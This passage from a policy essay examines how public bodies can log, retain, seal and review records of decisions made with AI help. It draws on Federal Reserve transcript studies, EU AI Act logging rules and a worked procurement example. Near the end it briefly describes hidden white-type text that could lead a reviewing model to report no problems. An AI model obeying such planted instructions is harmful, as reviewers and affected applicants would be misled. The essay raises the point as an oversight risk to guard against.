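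Newcomers did change more, for better and worse. When the committee discussed the economy, newcomers covered more topics and used more numbers, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. When it discussed how to set interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to their colleagues' topics. The researchers call the first effect discipline and the second conformity.

To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured a speaker's influence by whether other members later took up the topics the speaker had raised. Newcomers' influence grew after 1993, so they concluded that discipline probably outweighed conformity. That is encouraging, but more influence on the discussion doesn't necessarily mean better interest rate decisions. The method also can't detect any effect that was equally strong for newcomers and veterans.

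An earlier paper by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), reached a more negative conclusion. They used the transcripts to record whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal on interest rates, and found that members did so less often after 1993. Votes had always been public, but this measure included disagreement that the votes didn't show. Their result depends more heavily on comparing two periods, though, and Greenspan's growing reputation in the 1990s may also have made people less willing to contradict him. The two papers are compatible, since a member can arrive with better figures and still keep quiet about a disagreement.

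An official alone with a chatbot has no chairman to contradict, so recording is more likely to stop her from asking questions than from disagreeing. A new housing officer who is unsure what legally counts as overcrowding might ask a model in a private chat, but guess if her manager reads the log. But she might also check the model's summaries more carefully if she knows that a reviewer could compare them with the files.

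### The privilege for internal deliberation

Governments protect candour by keeping some internal advice secret. In the United States, the deliberative process privilege covers communications that officials exchange while deciding what to do. It doesn't normally cover plain facts, or a document that the agency adopts as the reasons for its decision, and a judge can override it if a party's need for the evidence is strong enough. The UK's Freedom of Information Act has similar exemptions, which public bodies usually have to weigh against the public interest in disclosure.

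The privilege, like Kentucky's exemption for preliminary drafts, fits an official's prompts better than a model's outputs. An official who asks a model "Would it look bad to refuse them?" is deliberating, but a model's summary of an applicant's medical letter mostly states facts.

One objection to secrecy is that it protects mistakes as well as frankness, and that the agency decides first what to withhold. The government did so in the humanities grants case until Judge McMahon overruled it. Officials also have an interest in predicting that openness will do terrible damage. Greenspan's prediction of damage at the Federal Reserve was partly right, but he did not foresee that members would come to meetings better prepared.

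### Ways to lower the costs

The Federal Reserve delays publication by five years, which reduces the loss of candour but does not remove it, since members still changed their behaviour. The delay also postpones accountability. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the committee left interest rates unchanged. The public could not read the discussion until February 2014, a few weeks after Ben Bernanke, chairman in 2008, had left office. A record released that late would be useless to someone who has been refused a flat, so long delays suit public release better than disclosure to the person affected.

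After a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, the Bank of England decided to publish, after eight years, transcripts of the meetings at which its committee reaches a decision, but not of the earlier, more exploratory discussion. An office could similarly let staff try out ideas with a chatbot off the record and keep only the exchange that produced the decision. The drawback is that someone could steer the result in the exploratory part, and a reviewer would never see, for example, ten rankings the chatbot produced before the one on file.

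Restricting who may look at the records, as the law does with cockpit recordings, avoids that problem because the evidence survives. OpenAI kept the chats covered by the preservation order in a separate system open only to a small, audited legal and security team. When it gave the publishers the 20 million chats, it used controls meant to stop them copying or printing irrelevant ones. For an office, the most useful restriction may be a rule that its own managers can't browse the log, which would make the new housing officer more willing to ask questions than a promise about what happens in five years would.

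Redaction works less well than people tend to expect. It can remove too little, as with the AOL searches, or too much, as with OpenAI's 19 billion redactions. Hiding a complainant's name from the person reviewing her complaint is also pointless. Redaction is more useful when a reviewer is looking for a pattern across hundreds of decisions and doesn't need to know who anyone is, or when one applicant's file mentions another family.

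A stricter option is to seal the log and open it only for a specific reason. The council could encrypt each decision's record so that opening it takes two keys, one held by the council and the other by an ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints. A complaint or court order would be enough to open that record, and the system would log who opened it and why. Filing records by decision lets a housing reviewer, who knows whose case it is, open only the relevant record. The publishers wanted millions of strangers' chats partly because nobody could say in advance which ones copied an article.

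Sealing has two weaknesses. People who don't know that AI affected them will never complain, so the ombudsman would also have to open a few records at random. And a council's policy can't bind a court. OpenAI had promised to delete chats, but had to keep them once a judge ordered it to. Only legislation can give a sealed record firm protection, as the law that stops US investigators from publishing cockpit audio does.

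A zero-retention agreement can at least keep the council from being drawn into its supplier's lawsuits, because the supplier stores nothing and the council keeps the only copy under its own rules. But the council must set up its own storage first, or it will have no record.

### Whether people move to unrecorded tools

All these measures fail if people take the sensitive part of their work elsewhere. The Federal Reserve once reacted to the prospect of disclosure by writing less down. Until 1976 it produced a detailed account of each meeting and published it after five years. It stopped that year, while Congress was considering a law to open up agencies' meetings and members feared earlier release.

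The Government in the Sunshine Act requires many agencies run by boards to deliberate in public. In 1995 a committee of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on government procedure, concluded that board members were avoiding open discussion by voting in writing and sending their staff to talk for them. Much of its evidence came from officials who disliked the law, but they were describing their own behaviour. This kind of avoidance also complicates the research on the Federal Reserve transcripts, because a member who stopped disagreeing with Greenspan in meetings may have started telephoning him beforehand.

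There is less evidence about AI. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, predicted that the preservation order would lead paying customers to switch to suppliers that made firmer promises to delete data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) said that organisations were rushing to sign zero-retention agreements, but gave no figures. The publishers' sanctions motion contains figures from before and after the spring of 2025 for ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" feature, which doesn't save conversations to the user's history. These figures might show whether users reacted to the order, but they are redacted in the public version.

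An office that starts logging could check whether it discourages staff from using the approved tool. If use falls by a third in the month after logging begins and the workload stays the same, some staff have probably given up on AI or switched to chatbots on their own phones. An anonymous survey could help to tell which. The difference matters because a decision made with a chatbot on a private phone leaves the reviewer with less evidence than a partial log would.

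## What an AI decision record should contain and how long to keep it

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets some of the rules on what to record and how long to keep it. Its logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The rules would not bind the housing officer's English council, but a council in Dublin that ranked applicants the same way would probably have to follow them.

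### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, these logs must help people notice when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also let the provider, usually the company that develops the system, monitor it after release, and let the deployer, the organisation that uses it, monitor it in operation.

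These purposes concern how well the system works, and Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, outputs or reasons, so a supplier could argue that version numbers, error messages and times of use are enough. The article lists minimum contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Someone who was wrongly matched could therefore find out who verified the match, but the article doesn't guarantee a similar record for someone refused housing.

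Developers who can choose what to log tend to leave out information that matters to the people affected. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 public software projects that all showed some concern for issues such as privacy or fairness. Even these projects did not log measures of how fairly the model treated different groups. Commercial suppliers may do better, but a vague legal duty to keep records gives them little reason to.

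Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

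An honest explanation under Article 86 depends on knowing what the system contributed to one decision, but the logs required by Article 12 need not record that. Article 86 also sets no deadline for asking. If an applicant asks after eight months and the deployer deleted the log after six, the deployer has to reconstruct an explanation from memory. Unlike the NEH's grantees, who were not told that AI was used, the applicant should at least know to ask, because Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use a listed system to make or assist a decision about them.

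The Act also lets an equality body or similar authority obtain documents through the national regulator. If these don't settle whether someone has broken the law, the authority can ask the regulator to organise a test of the system. The test could include rerunning the system on the original input, if somebody kept it.

An office that uses an ordinary chatbot for a high-risk task may take on the provider's obligations, including the logging requirements. Article 25 applies these obligations to anyone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Lawyers could dispute whether typing housing applications into a chatbot counts as such a change. If it does, and the chatbot's developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the developer does not have to help the office or give it documentation.

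### The postponed start and the missing standard

These duties were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The regulation left the wording of Articles 12, 19, 26 and 86 unchanged. But it requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit certain duties, possibly including those in Articles 12 and 19, for products covered by other EU laws that offer equal protection. This power does not cover the listed uses, so a system that ranks benefit claimants must still meet the full requirements.

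The right to an explanation in Article 86 may already apply. The postponement covers only the chapter containing Articles 12, 19 and 26, and Article 86 is in a later one. Read literally, the right has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk, and the right has no effect, until December 2027.

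Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their designs change significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The EU's standards bodies are supposed to turn general duties like Article 12 into specifications, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the draft stage in 2025. Without a finished standard, each supplier has to decide for itself which events are "relevant".

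### Choosing a retention period

Six months is short compared with the time people have to complain. In England, the local government ombudsman normally accepts complaints up to 12 months after a person learns of the problem. A council that deleted its logs after six months would have destroyed the ranking before the refused housing applicant's complaint arrived.

California's rule for employers is a better model. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the inputs about each applicant and the results. The four years start when the record is created or the employment decision is made, whichever is later. Workers generally have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the records should still exist when that deadline passes.

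The AI Act sets a much longer period for technical documentation, which a provider must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. Three years after a refusal, a reviewer could therefore learn how the provider had designed and tested the system, but perhaps not what the system had returned about the applicant.

The best starting point for a retention period is the last date on which someone could bring a complaint or lawsuit, plus a few months for it to reach the right office. If that deadline depends on when the person learns of the problem, telling people promptly about the AI's role makes it easier to justify deleting the record later. Deletion must stop once a complaint arrives. The July amendment lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain whatever the office needs to check compliance, but only for some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying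 model.

Different parts of a record can be kept for different lengths of time. The full exchange may include medical letters and details of other families, so a council might delete it after two years. It could keep the officer's one-page account for six years, with the private details removed.

### Proposals for fuller records

Several papers from 2026 propose records that contain much more than Article 12 requires. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that the right people should be able to work out and check what an agent decided and did, during a task and afterwards. They call this auditability and divide the work among several organisations. The agent's developer builds the logging, and the deployer adapts it to the task, protects the logs and sets up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating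 software must keep the agents' logs consistent. This division is useful for a council because it can't add logging to somebody else's product but can require it in a contract.

Their report also mentions OpenAI's proposal for an "action ledger", a list of an agent's actions that the user can check afterwards without having to approve each step. A housing officer could check the ledger and see that an agent had looked up the wrong tenant's arrears.

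In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that developers should design audit evidence for auditors, regulators and investigators, rather than relabel ordinary logs. For example, an officer may instruct one agent, which instructs a second, which uses a tool. Existing access-control software typically keeps only the most recent caller. Tallam's design keeps the whole chain and limits each agent to powers that everyone above it also had. In tests of the core software, the evidence could be reconstructed every time, but Tallam has not tested the full system with working agents.

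The decision record in *Brain API* also covers the options that the software rejected. In the paper's example, a compliance officer asks for a regulatory report on a dataset. The software considers four ways to produce it, including a service hosted in the United States and a job on the company's own computers. It removes any that break the rules on cost or location, then chooses from the rest. The record includes the request, the versions of the rules, the circumstances at the time, every option and the reasons for each rejection. In the tests, the record alone was enough to work out each decision again.

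That works because the reasons are formal rules. Even then, the system's rule language could express only 28 of 49 policies in a collection that administrators use to control cloud software. A housing officer's judgement that one family's overcrowding is worse than another's would be even harder to express as a formal rule, so she would have to write it in a sentence.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a record for agents that write software. A signed statement links each finished piece of code to logs of the sessions that produced it. The logs can include both the model requested and the exact release that responded, which would help when a model changes but keeps its name.

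Their format requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the names of human reviewers optional. It has no standard field for objections or for what a person thought before seeing the model's work. The other proposals also describe the software in detail and the people briefly, but in the NEH and West Midlands cases, the hardest facts to establish were about people.

### The fields of a decision record

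The following table combines the technical proposals with fields that would have helped in the earlier cases.

| Field | Question it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the person want to decide, and by what criteria? | *Brain API*; the undefined term "DEI" in the NEH case |
| Decider | Who had the authority, and who actually chose? | Tallam; the dispute over McDonald's role at the NEH |
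| Model and settings | Which system would a reviewer have to rerun? | Kainan and Hershman |
| Inputs as seen | What did the model receive, including hidden text and system instructions? | Bengio and colleagues; the white-type example |
| Full exchange | What did the model return, including discarded drafts? | Bengio and colleagues; California's law on police reports |
| Tool calls | What did the software look up or change? | Bengio and colleagues |
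| First view | What did the person think before seeing the AI's answer? | Zindulka and colleagues on memory; Fischhoff on hindsight |
| Accepted or rejected, and why | Did the person use judgement? | *Brain API*; the Washington Medical Commission |
| Dissent | Did anyone object, and on what grounds? | McDonald's email of 1 April |
| Who was told | Did colleagues and the person affected know about the AI? | Article 26 in Osborne Clarke; McDonald's testimony |
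| Later changes | Has anyone corrected the record or altered the system since? | Correction rules for clinical notes; the missing Boeing removal record |

Software can fill in the model, inputs, exchange and tool calls. It can also date each later change and store the record in a form that reveals tampering. The person has to write the rest, which usually takes a few sentences.

The first view is the easiest field to fake. An official can read the AI's answer and then write a "first" view that agrees with it. Software can make this harder by hiding the answer until the official has saved an entry, although the official could still consult another chatbot on a phone. Asking for a first view every time would annoy staff and produce entries like "no view yet". Asking for one in a random sample of routine cases and in all of the most serious cases would give a reviewer most of the benefit.

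The fields in this table are for decisions that somebody could challenge. Most AI use doesn't need a record this detailed. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten an email, for example, has made no decision about anyone, and the US National Archives' narrow rule suits that kind of exchange.

### One procurement decision at three levels of detail

Suppose a council needs a new roof for Mill Lane primary school. Northgate bids £412,000 and a rival, Calder, bids £398,000. Priya Shah, a procurement officer, asks a language model to compare the bids and then awards the contract to Northgate. The shortest useful record is a log entry:

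> 14 May. A language model compared two bids for the Mill Lane roof. P. Shah reviewed the result. The contract went to Northgate.

A fuller record, which might take Shah ten minutes, covers the human fields:

> I had to decide which bid offers better value over 25 years. I have authority up to £500,000. Before reading the model's comparison, I preferred Calder, which is £14,000 cheaper. I changed my mind because the comparison showed that Northgate guarantees its roof for 20 years and Calder only for 10. I ignored its claim that Northgate could start sooner, since both bids give 20 July as the start date. T. Osei in building services disagreed with me and thought Calder's materials were better. I have told both bidders that we used AI.

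The complete file also contains both bids as the model received them, the model version and settings, the system prompt, every message, and the result of each search. It is about 50,000 tokens long.

Calder complains that it offered a 20-year guarantee. With the log entry alone, a reviewer can confirm that Shah used AI but can't tell whether the guarantee mattered. Shah's account shows that the guarantee decided the contract. The complete file shows how the mistake happened. Calder's bid guarantees the roof for 20 years on page 31 and the gutters for 10 years on page 34, and the model reported the gutters' 10 years as the guarantee for the roof.

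The complete file would not be enough alone, because it would prove that the model had misread the bid, but Shah might have preferred Northgate anyway. Her account makes that defence difficult, which is one reason officials may resist writing such notes. It also protects her from a worse suspicion by giving an innocent reason for switching to the more expensive bid.

### What storing, reading and sampling cost

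Suppose a large organisation makes 10,000 such decisions a year, each with a 50,000-token file. At about four bytes per token of plain English text, those 500 million tokens take up about 2 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Adding 20 MB of scanned documents per decision raises the total to about 200 GB, still less than an ordinary hard drive holds. Backups, security and staff to answer requests will cost far more than the disk.

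Reading the files is a much bigger burden. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, each file contains 37,500 words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs two and a half hours to read one file and 25,000 hours to read all 10,000, which is a year's work for about 16 people at 1,600 hours each. If every decision also has a 400-word account like Shah's, one person could read all the accounts in about 270 hours and open the full file only when something looked wrong.

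Officials write those accounts themselves, however, so a reviewer should also read some complete files at random. The chance that a sample of *n* decisions includes at least one with a particular fault is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here *p* is the share of all decisions with the fault. For a fault in 1% of decisions, the chance that a sample of 200 includes at least one case is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reading the sample takes 500 hours. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 files and 750 hours. For a fault in one decision per thousand, the chance with a sample of 200 is about 18%.

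The formula assumes that the reviewer chooses files at random from a complete list. If an official could keep embarrassing decisions off the list, the percentages would be unreliable. The 87% figure is only the chance that the sample contains a faulty file. If a tired reviewer notices faults half the time, the chance of detecting one falls to about 63%.

Finding one case does not show how common the fault is. If two of the 200 sampled files contain it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. If none do, the rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 decisions a year. A random sample is therefore good for discovering common problems, but when an applicant complains, someone needs to read her file, because the sample is a poor basis for telling her that the decision about her was sound.

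### Using AI to review the records

A language model could read all 500 million tokens in the time a person takes to read a few files, and it would cost about £1,000 at an assumed price of £2 per million tokens. Organisations will be strongly tempted to leave the reviewing to AI. They should use ordinary software for some checks, such as confirming that every record has an owner and a model version. Kainan and Hershman distinguish checks of this kind from questions that need interpretation, such as whether a piece of code meets a requirement written in prose. A language model can attempt these questions, but its answers need checking.

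False alarms are the most obvious drawback. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 files are faulty, and an AI reader catches 49% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, matching the rates of one reader in the *Hearsay* experiments. It would catch 49 faulty files and wrongly flag 495 good ones, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. People would need around 1,360 hours to read everything it flagged. A reader that matched the one that flagged more readily in the experiments would catch 85 faulty files but wrongly flag more than 4,000 good ones. The rates for housing or procurement files could be quite different.

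Faults the AI misses are more worrying, since nobody will open those files. If the reviewing model resembles the one that helped with the decision, it may misread Calder's guarantee in the same way. An instruction in white type that misled the first model could also mislead the second, or could direct any model reading the file to report no problems. Bengio and colleagues warn of a related danger at AI developers, where staff increasingly use AI to oversee AI and may struggle to verify that oversight.

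Using a different company's model to review the records reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it, and it means sending private files to another supplier. The reviewing model should not be able to change or delete the records it reads. If anyone acts on its conclusions, for example by closing a complaint, those conclusions need to be recorded too.

The organisation can measure how well its AI reviewer works by planting known faults in copies of real files. If the reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted faults, it probably catches between about 66% and 90% of faults of that kind. People should also read a random sample of the files it passed, to look for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. The organisation needs to repeat both checks whenever the supplier changes the reviewer's model.
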